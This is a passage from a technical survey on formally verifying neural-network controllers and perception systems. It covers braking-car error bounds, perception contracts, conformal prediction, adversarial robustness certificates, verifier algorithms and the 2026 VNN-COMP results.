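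The replies work best where a short list of measurable quantities captures the harm, as distance and speed do for a rear-end collision. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by a co-author of the original proposal, drew the question of how anyone would specify that an AI system must not exploit human psychology, a harm that no such list captures. Faster theorem proving does not help here, because a prover cannot start without a precise statement.

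## Which of the three properties imply the others

Proofs about learning-enabled systems take a lot of work, so it helps to know when proving one property also proves another. In the table, a system is safe if the closed loop never reaches a bad state, and δ is a limit on sensor error.

| If a system... | does it follow that it... | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| gives the same output under any noise or attack | is safe? | No |
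| is safe with perfect sensors | gives the same output for all similar inputs? | No |
| is safe with perfect sensors | is safe with sensor errors? | No |
| is safe with every sensor error up to δ | is safe with perfect sensors? | Yes, because zero is one of these errors |
| is safe with every sensor error up to δ | is safe from an attacker? | Only if the attacker's false readings also stay within δ of the truth |
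| is safe from an attacker who can cause any error up to δ | is safe with every sensor error up to δ? | Yes, for the same sensor |

### Controllers that ignore their sensors

A controller can be robust to sensor noise and attacks without being safe. Suppose the braking car has a controller that never brakes. It gives the same command for every reading, so no noise or attack can change that command. The controller is therefore locally robust at every input, with any perturbation radius, but the car still hits the obstacle at 20 m/s.

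This controller fails the noise property in its original form, which requires f(x + n) to lie in Y(x), the set of acceptable outputs for the true value x. The error n can be zero, so the output must also be acceptable when the sensor is perfect. A robustness proof can therefore help rule out a crash only if Y(x) excludes the commands that lead to one. If Y(x) just contains whatever the network outputs at x, a controller that never brakes satisfies the property.

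A controller that always brakes stops the car long before the obstacle, and noise and attacks cannot change its command. It has all three properties, but the car is unusable. A specification therefore has to require progress as well as safety. The spacecraft proof, for example, also showed that the spacecraft eventually docks. For the car, a suitable requirement is that the controller must not brake while the obstacle is more than 40 m away. With perfect sensors, every braking threshold from 27 to 40 m then meets both requirements.

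Progress is harder to define for a car in traffic. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) rule out always braking by asking that their safety method interfere as little as possible with normal driving. They concede that interference is difficult to measure and use extra travel time as a substitute.

### A useful controller has to switch somewhere

With a threshold of 28.5 m, the car brakes at a reading of 28.5 m and drives on at 28.51 m. The controller is not locally robust at the threshold for any radius, however small. With perfect sensors it is still safe, because both commands are acceptable at that distance.

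Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove that every classifier with real-valued inputs and more than one output has such a point. They conclude that efforts to certify robustness are "necessarily futile". This conclusion is too strong, because their proof treats every point of the input space as a possible input. If the real inputs for two labels are far apart, a classifier can change its output in the gap between them and be robust at every input it will receive. The braking car has no such gap, since it can take a reading at any distance.

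*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) avoids the problem with an extra output that means "uncertain". Two inputs within ε of each other must receive the same label unless at least one receives "uncertain". For example, the car's network could output "brake" up to 28.5 m, "uncertain" between 28.5 and 30.5 m, and "drive on" from 30.5 m. Two readings less than 2 m apart would never produce contradictory labels. But the car still needs a command when the network outputs "uncertain". If it brakes, the command switches at 30.5 m instead.

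A switch between two commands is harmless if it lies in the range where both are acceptable. To tolerate errors as well, it must be far enough from both ends of that range.

### The braking car with errors and an attacker

Suppose a reading can be too long by up to δ. The car may then fail to brake at any true distance above T − δ, where T is the threshold. It travels another 2 m before the next reading, so it may begin to brake with only slightly more than T − δ − 2 metres left. It needs 25 m, which gives

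T ≥ 27 + δ

The table shows roughly how fast the car can still be going when it hits the obstacle.

| Threshold | Perfect sensor | Errors up to 1 m | Attacker adds up to 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 m | Safe | 4.0 m/s | 8.9 m/s |
| 27.5 m | Safe | 2.8 m/s | 8.5 m/s |
| 28.5 m | Safe | Safe | 7.5 m/s |
| 32 m | Safe | Safe | Safe |

With a threshold of 27.5 m and an error of 1 m, the sensor can read just over 27.5 m when the obstacle is 26.5 m away. The car then starts braking at 24.5 m and hits the obstacle at √(400 − 16 · 24.5) = 2.8 m/s. A threshold of 28.5 m tolerates this error, but an attacker who adds 5 m to the reading can delay braking until 21.5 m, and the car then hits the obstacle at 7.5 m/s. The threshold must be 32 m to tolerate this attack. A proof that assumes perfect sensors succeeds for all four thresholds, so it doesn't help in choosing among them.

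The 32 m threshold also covers ordinary distance errors of up to 5 m, but not errors in other sensors. If the speedometer reads 2 m/s too low, a driver who intends to travel at 20 m/s is travelling at 22 m/s. The car then needs 30.25 m to stop and covers 2.2 m between readings. Even with a perfect distance sensor, it may not start braking until it is 29.8 m from the obstacle, and then hit it at about 2.7 m/s.

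Nor does safety protect against attackers with other aims, such as leading the car to a different destination.

The progress requirement limits how much error any threshold can tolerate. A reading may also be too short by δ, so a car that must not brake beyond 40 m needs T ≤ 40 − δ. Both conditions can hold only if δ is at most 6.5 m, and at that limit the threshold must be 33.5 m. With an error of 7 m, a reading of 33.9 m could come from a car 26.9 m away, which has to brake, or from one 40.9 m away, which must not. No rule based on that reading alone can be right in both cases.

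### Joining two proofs

The threshold calculation separates the controller from the sensor, because it uses only the size of the sensor's error. The same separation works for more complicated systems. Let x_t be the true state at time t. The perception component produces an estimate y_t = h(x_t, e), where e describes conditions such as light and weather. The result needs two assumptions:

1. *The controller tolerates errors.* The closed loop never reaches a bad state from a permitted start, as long as every estimate is within δ of the true state. Let R be the set of all states it can reach under such estimates.
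2. *Perception stays within the error.* For every state x in R and all permitted conditions e, ‖h(x, e) − x‖ ≤ δ.

Together, the two assumptions imply that the closed loop with its actual perception component is safe. The proof is by induction. The starting state is in R. If x_t is in R, the second assumption puts the estimate y_t within δ of x_t, so the next state is reachable under such estimates and is therefore also in R. Every state of the run is thus in R, which contains no bad state by the first assumption.

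Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, prove a similar result that requires perception to be accurate wherever the real system goes. A rough set that certainly contains all the reachable states is enough, though they note that the requirement may seem circular because nobody knows where the system goes until the analysis is finished. In the version above, engineers can compute R from the controller and the vehicle's motion alone.

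The division also removes the need to define the correct output for every possible picture. *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (Hsieh, 2023) treats the camera and the network as one component that estimates the car's position, so the correct output is the car's true position.

If the second assumption also holds for every image an attacker can produce, the result covers the attacker too.

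A single limit δ for all states is usually stricter than necessary. With a threshold of 28.5 m, the braking car is safe if the reading is at most 28.5 m whenever the true distance is between 25 and 27 m. The car takes exactly one reading in that range unless it has already braked. The sensor could miss the obstacle at 60 m without causing a collision.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract is an error limit that can vary with the state. It is a function M that assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of permitted estimates. Li and colleagues require two things of it:

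- *Conformance:* the real perception component always gives an estimate in M(x).
- *Correctness:* the system is safe if the controller receives any estimates that M permits.

The same induction proof works with M(x) in place of the ball of radius δ. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares a contract to a speedometer that is never wrong by more than 5 miles per hour. A driver who keeps the reading at least 5 miles per hour below the limit never speeds.

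Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, built early contracts of this type for a car that keeps to its lane and a robot that follows rows of corn. They used data to find the typical estimate for each state, then made the permitted set around it as large as safety allowed. The resulting contracts are always correct, but the real perception component may not conform to them. In some conditions more than 90 percent of its estimates conformed, but conformity was poor in parts of the state space.

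Li and colleagues applied contracts to a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. It begins 2.3 km from the touchdown point and has to stay inside a corridor that narrows towards the runway. A neural network finds marked points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The algorithm searches for lighting conditions in which the landing is safe:

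1. Sample many positions and lighting conditions, and fit a contract that contains a chosen share of the estimates.
2. Compute all the states the aircraft can reach if its estimates obey the contract.
3. If they all lie inside the corridor, stop with a proof of correctness.
4. If at some moment they all lie outside, report a counterexample.
5. Otherwise, divide the starting states into smaller sets, remove some of the lighting conditions in which perception is poor, and repeat.

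After 12 rounds, the algorithm had a correct contract for one set of starting positions. The contract held for 92.4 percent of the 40,000 sampled estimates. The excluded conditions included a low sun whose glare hid the runway markings, although the general light level was close to normal.

The proof of correctness does not guarantee a safe landing, because 7.6 percent of the estimates broke the contract. Li and colleagues therefore simulated 30 landings in the accepted conditions. All 30 stayed in the corridor, though one left the set of states computed from the contract. In the excluded conditions, 8 of 10 landings failed. The contract separates better conditions from worse ones, but 30 successes rule out only failure rates above about 10 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

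A better network verifier still could not show that a perception network meets its contract. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a contract compares the network's estimate with the true state of the world. A network verifier relates only the network's outputs to its inputs, and the true state is not one of the inputs. Engineers therefore have to check conformance on data for which they know the true state, from a simulator or a vehicle with extra instruments.

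The missing true state is also a problem during operation. Miao and colleagues solve it by using the contract in reverse. Like the filter of Rober and colleagues, their method considers all states that could have produced the estimate, then picks the most dangerous one and gives the command suited to it. For a braking car with a sensor error of up to 1 m, this amounts to raising the threshold by 1 m.

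Miao and colleagues tested the method in a simulator on a car that follows another vehicle and keeps to its lane. They combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all of them with perfect perception, but with real perception networks it collided or left its lane in 45, including every scenario with fog or rain. The correction made 33 of these safe and increased travel time by an average of 2.8 percent. In the other 12, the true state was sometimes not among the states the method inferred, so the theorem did not apply.

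The method also assumes that a command that is safe in the more dangerous state is safe in the less dangerous one. This is true of braking for an obstacle ahead, but doubtful for steering. A car near the left edge of its lane has to steer right, which is dangerous if it is actually near the right edge.

### When the error limit sometimes fails

Suppose each estimate breaks the contract with probability at most q. Over N estimates, the probability that at least one breaks it is at most Nq, whether or not the errors are independent. A run in which every estimate conforms is safe, so

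Pr(the run is safe) ≥ 1 − Nq

A ten-minute drive with ten readings per second has 6,000 readings. For a 99 percent guarantee over the whole drive, the failure rate q must be at most 0.01/6,000, or about 1.7 in a million. Showing this by sampling, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 1.8 million estimates without a failure. With the landing study's q of 7.6 percent, the formula guarantees nothing after 13 estimates.

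The formula is pessimistic when errors cluster in a few bad runs. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, therefore use a limit for the whole run. In its simplest form, conformal prediction works as follows:

1. Record a number of complete runs, say 99, and note the largest perception error in each.
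2. Sort these 99 errors and take the 95th smallest as the limit.
3. A new run from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so its largest error is within the limit with probability at least 95 percent.
4. Prove that the controller is safe for every error within the limit. The new run is then safe with probability at least 95 percent.

A limit based on the worst moment of each run may be too loose for the proof in step 4. Geng and colleagues reduce this problem by setting a separate limit for each region of the state space, since a camera, for example, may blur only at high speed. They tested this on a simulated car that climbs a hill using camera images and on a small racing car with a lidar. In both cases, the computed sets of reachable states were much smaller than with limits that vary only with time.

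The 95 percent is an average over random starting states and errors, so runs from a particular starting state could fail much more often. The guarantee also requires the new run to come from the same source as the recorded ones, and it no longer holds if the weather changes. An attacker deliberately breaks this condition, so a probabilistic error limit can establish tolerance to noise but not resistance to attack.

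Counting every broken contract as a failure is also pessimistic, because a single bad estimate often does no harm. The survey by Mitra and colleagues describes methods that calculate the probability of a harmful sequence of estimates. Engineers measure how often the network gives each possible estimate for each true state. They combine these frequencies with a model of the controller and the vehicle, and a program computes, for example, the probability that a taxiing aircraft ever leaves the taxiway. Such models usually treat the errors at successive steps as independent once the state is known, so they would underestimate the danger of low sun that blinds a camera for several seconds.

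### Misclassifications that cause no accident

If many perception errors are harmless, a search for every possible misclassification wastes effort. Seshia, Jha and Dreossi (2020), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, propose looking only for realistic errors that make the whole system violate its specification. Their example is an emergency braking system that has to stay at least 2 m from any obstacle. The search has four steps:

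1. Assume a perfect image classifier and find the situations in which the system meets the specification.
2. Assume a classifier that is wrong about every image and find the situations in which the system still meets it.
3. Take the situations that are safe in step 1 but not in step 2. These are the ones in which the classifier's errors could matter.
4. Search these situations for images that the real classifier gets wrong, by moving the other car or changing the brightness, and simulate the whole system to see whether the error leads to a violation.

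The first two steps need no images, so they take much less computation than the fourth. But step 2 assumes that the worst case is a classifier that is always wrong. A classifier that alternates between right and wrong answers could be worse, as repeated reversals were for the aircraft, and the search would then miss some dangerous situations.

Dangerous errors can be hard to remove even after they are found. Seshia and colleagues trained a network to recognise cows on the road, then found positions and colours of the cow that led the car to hit it. They retrained the network with images it had misclassified, and it reached about 92 percent accuracy on validation images. With the cow in those positions and colours, the car still hit it, but at a lower speed because it started braking earlier.

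In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) show that an attack can fool a network without making the car that uses it run a stop sign. They printed stop signs altered by published attacks, filmed them from the road and fed the measured detection rates into a driving simulator. By the usual measure, the best attack hid the sign 71 percent of the time. Yet at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, the simulated car never crossed the stop line under any of the attacks.

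The 71 percent is an average over distances of up to 45 m. The detector almost never recognised even an unaltered sign beyond 20 m, and over the full range it missed the unaltered sign about 66 percent of the time. The attacks also worked badly at the distances that matter for stopping. At 30 miles per hour the car needs about 15 m to stop, and between 15 and 20 m the detector still found the sign in 90 percent of frames under one attack. The car's tracking program stores a sign once it has been detected, so detections in a few frames were enough.

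These results show that a car can obey stop signs without a robust detector, but not that such a car is secure. Wang and colleagues then designed attacks around the car's braking distance and tracking program, and the violation rate rose from zero to about 70%. The braking car shows why the timing of an attack matters. If the car's threshold is 28.5 m, an attacker has to falsify at most two readings, those taken between 28.5 and 25 m from the obstacle.

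### Networks that miss real changes

Robustness can also make a system less safe. Suppose an engineer labels a distance of 30 m "drive on" and certifies that the braking car's network gives the same output for every reading within 5 m of that distance. The certificate is valid, but it guarantees that the car does not brake until the obstacle is less than 25 m away. Even with perfect sensors, the car can hit the obstacle at about 5.7 m/s. The radius is too large because it includes distances at which driving on is unsafe.

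Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found the same fault in networks that read handwritten digits. They call a network excessively invariant if it keeps its answer when a small change has turned the image into something else. Formally, they look for an image x* within ε of the original x such that

f(x*) = f(x), although the correct label of x* differs from that of x

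Their main target was a network with a certified accuracy of 87 percent, at a radius that lets each pixel change by up to 40 percent of the full brightness range. One of the researchers altered 50 digits by hand within this radius, trying to turn each into a different digit, and 40 people then labelled the results. The network agreed with these people on only 12 percent of the hand-altered digits. It agreed with them on 63 percent of another 100 digits altered by a program. The certificate was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed that the network would keep the original label even when people saw a different digit.

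On altered digits that people read as a new digit, an ordinary network agreed with them 51 percent of the time, while five networks built to be robust agreed 8 to 27 percent of the time. In a further test, the networks trained for larger radii were more vulnerable to these changes.

Using a smaller radius does not fully solve the problem. Faint grain across a whole picture can change it more, as measured by a norm, than a few strokes that turn a 3 into a 5. A radius small enough to exclude the strokes therefore also excludes some harmless grain. A different measure of distance would help only if it put every picture closer to all pictures of the same thing than to any picture of something else. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task, because anyone who had one could label a new picture by finding the nearest of a few labelled examples.

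The radii currently used for photographs are much smaller, but the problem is already measurable. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked their best CIFAR-10 network within the standard radius of 8/255 and showed people the images that fooled it. From this small study, they estimate that the original label no longer fits about 10 percent of attacked images. A network that scored 100 percent on this test would therefore have to disagree with people about some of the images.

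A network can also certify its label for an image that an attacker has already changed. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, notes that a certificate is usually read as the distance to the nearest attack, which assumes that nobody has attacked the image yet. If an attacker has changed the image by less than the certified radius, the original is within that radius, so the network would have given it the same label. If the change was larger, the certified label may be wrong.

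## How verifiers prove the properties and how far they reach

Many input-output specifications, bounded sensor errors and norm-bounded attacks lead to the same kind of query. The same program can therefore often produce both a certificate for a photograph and a proof about an aircraft controller, though the two mean different things. Verifiers answer the query by computing bounds on the network's output and splitting the inputs into cases until the bounds are tight enough.

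### One query for three properties

The query asks for a counterexample. Each input i has a lower limit l_i and an upper limit u_i, and linear inequalities describe the unwanted outputs. Is there an input x such that

l_i ≤ x_i ≤ u_i for each i, and f(x) is unwanted?

If the verifier shows that no such x exists, it has proved the property. The table gives an example of each kind.

| Property | Limits on the inputs | Unwanted output |
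|---|---|---|
| Safety specification (ACAS Xu property 3) | Distance from 1500 to 1800 feet, with similar limits on the angles and speeds | "Clear of conflict" has the lowest score |
| Sensor noise in a braking controller | Distance from 25.5 to 26.5 m, speed from 19.8 to 20.2 m/s | A braking command below 8 m/s² |
| Attack on a photograph | Each colour value within 2/255 of the original | A wrong label scores at least as high as the right one |

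The verifier receives only the numbers, so it makes no difference whether a situation, a sensor or an attacker determined them.

Some requirements must be rewritten before a verifier can prove them. Standard robustness, for example, limits how far each output may move from its value at x̂. Wurm turns this into a question about labels by building a larger network that outputs the differences f_i(x) − f_i(x̂), their negatives, and the constant Δ. If Δ is the largest output everywhere in the ball around x̂, no output of the original network changes by more than Δ within that ball.

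Other requirements need more than one query or a different method. Verifying a network against a patch on a road sign takes a separate query for each position the patch could take. Separate bounds on each input cannot describe an ℓ2 ball exactly, because its surface is curved. Closed-loop proofs combine many queries with a model of the vehicle's motion. Proofs that cover probabilistic noise also require bounds on probabilities.

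### Bounding a small network by hand

A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to compare the main methods. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and let

y = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b), where a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂

The task is to prove that y is at most 2.5.

The simplest method, *interval bounds*, passes a range of values through the network one step at a time. Both a and b lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is too high because the method ignores that a and b depend on the same inputs. They could both equal 2 only if x₁ were 2.

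*Linear relaxation.* A tighter method keeps the bounds as formulas in x₁ and x₂. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the graph of the ReLU never rises above the straight line between its end points:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

With l = −2 and u = 2, this line is z/2 + 1. Adding the lines for a and b gives y ≤ (a + b)/2 + 2. The x₂ terms in a and b cancel, so this bound equals x₁ + 2, which is at most 3.

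*Branch and bound.* A bound of 3 still does not prove the property, so the verifier splits the problem by the sign of a:

1. If a is negative, ReLU(a) is 0, so y is at most b/2 + 1. Since b is at most 2, y is at most 2.
2. If a is zero or positive, ReLU(a) equals a. The bound a + b/2 + 1 still reaches 3 at x₁ = x₂ = 1, so the verifier splits this half again, by the sign of b.
3. If b is also zero or positive, y = a + b = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
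4. If b is negative, y = a = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2.

Every case gives a bound of 2, which proves the property. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 the network outputs exactly 2, so the bound is the true maximum.

The verifier could also split the inputs. For x₁ ≤ 0, linear relaxation gives y ≤ 4/3. For x₁ ≥ 0, it gives y ≤ 8/3, which is too high, but splitting that half at x₂ = 0 gives y ≤ 2.5 on both sides. The bounds on these three boxes also prove the property. Splitting inputs works well for networks with 5 inputs, such as those in ACAS Xu, but not for networks that take photographs with thousands of inputs.

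*Mixed-integer programming* leaves the splitting to a general optimisation program. For each neuron with input z and output r, it introduces a variable d that must be 0 or 1, with the conditions

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u·d, r ≤ z − l(1 − d)

These conditions force r to equal z when d is 1 and 0 when d is 0. If the optimiser temporarily allows fractions for d, then for l = −2 and u = 2 the last two conditions together give r ≤ z/2 + 1, the same line as before.

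### Tools that use these methods

Ladner and colleagues describe the 13 tools in the 2026 competition. Most combine several methods. The table lists some of the tools that use each method.

| Method | Upper bound on y in the example | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 4 | Agate, n2v |
| Linear relaxation | 3 | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, Bright, SuperSimple |
| Zonotopes | 3 | CORA, PyRAT, n2v |
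| Branch and bound on neurons | 2 | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT, CORA, NeuralSAT |
| Exact analysis with star sets | 2 | nnenum, NNV |
| Mixed-integer programming | 2 | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck |

A zonotope describes a set of values as a centre plus a sum of independent ranges. In the example, y is 1 + x₁ + e₃/2 + e₄/2, where e₃ and e₄ are unknown numbers between −1 and 1, so y is again at most 3. A star set is a more flexible shape whose limits can be any linear inequalities. Exact analysis splits the star set in two wherever a ReLU changes from zero to positive.

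α,β-CROWN adds two refinements to linear relaxation. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU, and the tool adjusts α for each neuron to get the tightest bound. After a split, a multiplier β brings the new condition, such as a ≥ 0, into the calculation. NeuralSAT borrows a technique from programs that solve logic puzzles. When it has ruled out a combination of neuron states, it records the combination so that it never has to explore it again.

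Many tools look for a counterexample before they attempt a proof. The usual method, projected gradient descent, moves an input in small steps towards a violation and returns it to the permitted box whenever it leaves. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, uses this search followed by linear relaxation without any splitting. In the main part of the 2026 competition, it found 1,007 counterexamples, against 1,182 for the best tool, but only 544 proofs against 1,982, so the advanced methods matter mostly for proofs.

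### How hard the problem is

Each ReLU is either zero or positive, so 300 ReLUs have up to 2^300 combinations of states, or about 10^90. A verifier can skip most of them if its bounds show that many neurons never change state. In the worst case, however, every known method takes exponentially many steps.

The search for a counterexample is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, and an NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. A proposed solution to this search can list which neurons are zero and which are positive. With those states fixed, the network is linear, and a fast algorithm can determine whether some input produces both those states and an unwanted output.

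Researchers show that the search is as hard as any problem in NP by translating 3-SAT, a known hard problem, into a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each with three terms, such as "p or not q or r". If 1 means true and 0 means false, this clause fails only when p = 0, q = 1 and r = 0. The neuron ReLU(q − p − r) outputs 1 in that case and 0 in all others. A network that starts from 1 and subtracts one such neuron for each clause therefore outputs 1 only if every clause is true. A second output can exclude fractions, because p − ReLU(2p − 1) is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 but positive in between. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the first output can reach 1 while the second is zero would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

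Proving that no counterexample exists is the opposite question, and its class is called co-NP. Wurm shows how the difficulty depends on the property and the norm:

- For ReLU networks and the ℓ∞ norm, classification, standard and Lipschitz robustness around one input are all co-NP-complete, as is checking a general input-output specification. Standard robustness for all pairs of inputs is in the same class.
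- For networks without any ReLUs or other nonlinear steps, these problems have fast algorithms under the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms.
- For the ℓ2 norm, classification and standard robustness are at least as hard as for ℓ∞. The argument that a counterexample is quick to check no longer applies, because the ball's equation is quadratic, and Wurm presumes that the problems are harder.

The difference may matter less in practice for classification robustness. Once the neuron states are fixed, searching an ℓ2 ball for a wrong label is a convex problem, which numerical solvers usually handle well.

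Two papers in October 2026 refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT needs exponential time. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) discusses them. The refutation removes the lower bounds on running time that assumed the hypothesis, but it does not remove NP-hardness.

NP-hardness describes the worst case, and real networks may be much easier to verify. The number of neurons that can change state within the permitted inputs often affects the difficulty more than the total number of neurons. The competition's ReluSplitter benchmark uses this to make problems harder without changing what the network computes. For example, if a neuron's input z always lies between 1 and 3, its output is z. The expression ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2 gives the same output, but both of its neurons can change state.

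Memory also limits the size of the networks that verifiers can handle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard linear relaxation keeps the weights and the coefficients of all the bounding lines on one graphics processor. They divide this data among several processors, using techniques developed for training large models.

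*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* divides the proof instead. In the simplest case, the network consists of a first part g and a second part h. The verifier chooses a set M of intermediate values and proves two smaller statements:

for every x in X, g(x) lies in M, and for every m in M, h(m) lies in Y

Together, the two statements prove the property for the whole network. Choosing M is difficult because the first statement fails if M is too small and the second fails if it is too large. The method therefore refines M repeatedly.

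### The 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) gives the broadest picture of what the tools can do. Its 2026 edition had 3,618 problems on 553 networks. The organisers ran every tool on rented cloud computers of equal cost. Each problem had its own time limit, such as 116 seconds for ACAS Xu. The limits within one benchmark could normally total no more than six hours.

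A benchmark entered the regular track if at least half the participants voted for it, and the others formed an extended track. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points received a score of 100, and the others received scores in proportion to their points. The penalty for one wrong result canceled the points from 15 correct ones.

The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, so the highest possible score was 2,400.

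| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
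| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94 percent of the problems and Vibecheck 92 percent. Vibecheck was new in 2026. Its two developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming agent, and it had no incorrect results.

The last column includes claimed violations that lacked a valid counterexample, as well as false proofs. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, nnenum solved 841 of 1,080 problems, but penalties for 54 errors reduced its score there to 2.9 out of 100.

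A tool in this table can also be credited with a correct "proved" without having a proof. SobolBox samples a network's outputs and looks for extreme values near the most promising samples. If it finds no violation, it may report the property as proved, although its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". On ACAS Xu it reported 115 properties as proved, and none was counted as wrong. The penalty for wrong answers discourages careless guesses. But guessing that a property holds still gains points on average if more than 93.75 percent of such guesses are right, so a high score does not establish that a tool is sound.

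### Robustness and domain specifications among the benchmarks

The benchmarks cover general robustness and domain specifications. The table sorts the regular-track benchmarks by what they require and gives how many problems α,β-CROWN, the winner, solved.

| Requirement | Benchmarks | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| General robustness: the output withstands small pixel changes | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, ViT, CORA, certified training, YOLO, traffic signs, VGG16 | 975 | 770 |
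| Robustness to camera movement, slanting or rewording | MetaRoom, distribution shift, safeNLP | 1,252 | 1,251 |
| Domain specifications | ACAS Xu, NN4Sys, LSNC, ml4acopf, LinearizeNN, cGAN, cersyve | 622 | 620 |
| Robustness and domain specifications mixed | Collins remaining life, ReluSplitter | 182 | 182 |
| Artificial problems | SAT ReLU, SoundnessBench, TLL | 192 | 191 |
| Malware classification, without a published description | MalBeWare | 150 | 150 |

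Of the 209 problems that α,β-CROWN left unsolved, 205 are in the first row. This does not show that domain specifications are inherently easier, because their networks mostly have few inputs, whereas an image has thousands. The teams behind CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT also removed problems that basic linear relaxation could already prove, leaving harder ones.

The domain specifications cover much more than vehicles. In ml4acopf, a network predicts how electricity should flow through a power grid, and the property limits how far the prediction may violate the grid's constraints. Checking those constraints requires sines and cosines, which the competition's older file format could not express. The benchmark's designers therefore added the check to the network as extra layers, so the network being verified contains part of the specification. NN4Sys includes networks that estimate where a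 record is stored in a database, and the property limits their error. In cGAN, one network generates a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network's estimate of the distance must be close to the one requested.

### Network size and difficulty

An ACAS Xu network has 13,000 parameters. In 2017, a verification run on these networks could take days and sometimes did not finish. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, each within the 116-second limit.

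The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGG16, has 138 million parameters, more than 10,000 times as many. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the network's properties, and three other tools proved at least 15. But some of these properties allow changes to only a single pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 inputs. A tool can therefore prove properties of a very large network without proving much about how it behaves on ordinary variations of a photograph.

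A small network can be harder to verify than a large one. The LSNC benchmark concerns the stability of a simulated quadrotor drone, and its network has only 275 parameters and 6 inputs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 problems, proving the property in 68 of them. PyRAT, which proved 15 properties of VGG16, proved none of the 68. The input region is much larger relative to the network, so the bounds on a single neuron can be very loose.

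The traffic-sign networks are also difficult to verify because they reduce many internal values to +1 or −1, so a tiny change can make a value jump. No tool proved robustness for any of the 45 problems. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36, and the other 9 remained undecided.

Verification can still be slow for networks trained to be certifiable. On the six certifiably trained networks from the discussion of attacks, α,β-CROWN timed out on 5 percent of the problems overall, and on 14.3 percent for the wide CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 2/255. The competition's benchmark includes, by design, many slow problems from these networks. With about six minutes per problem, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20.

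### What changed after 2025

The number of competing tools grew quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams submitted tools and one withdrew. α,β-CROWN won that year too, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. The regular track had 16 benchmarks in 2025 and 24 in 2026. Because the problems changed, the totals for the two years do not measure progress, and Ladner and colleagues suggest keeping some benchmarks specifically to measure it.

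One new benchmark uses the new VNN-LIB 2.0 file format to compare runs of ACAS Xu networks and test monotonicity, which requires an output to move in a consistent direction as an input changes. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50 of the benchmark's properties, so the networks are not monotonic in the ways tested.

The organisers also stopped accepting counterexamples that fall slightly outside the input limits. In earlier years, one tool could prove a property for the exact limits while another found a counterexample just outside them, and both answers could count as correct.

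### Rounding errors and differences between machines

The hand calculation above used exact numbers, but computers round. Neural networks often use single-precision numbers, which have 24 significant binary digits and so can represent 16,777,216 but not 16,777,217. A computer that adds 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracts 16,777,216 gets 0. If it subtracts first and then adds 1, it gets 1. Two machines that add the same terms in a different order can therefore compute different outputs from the same network.

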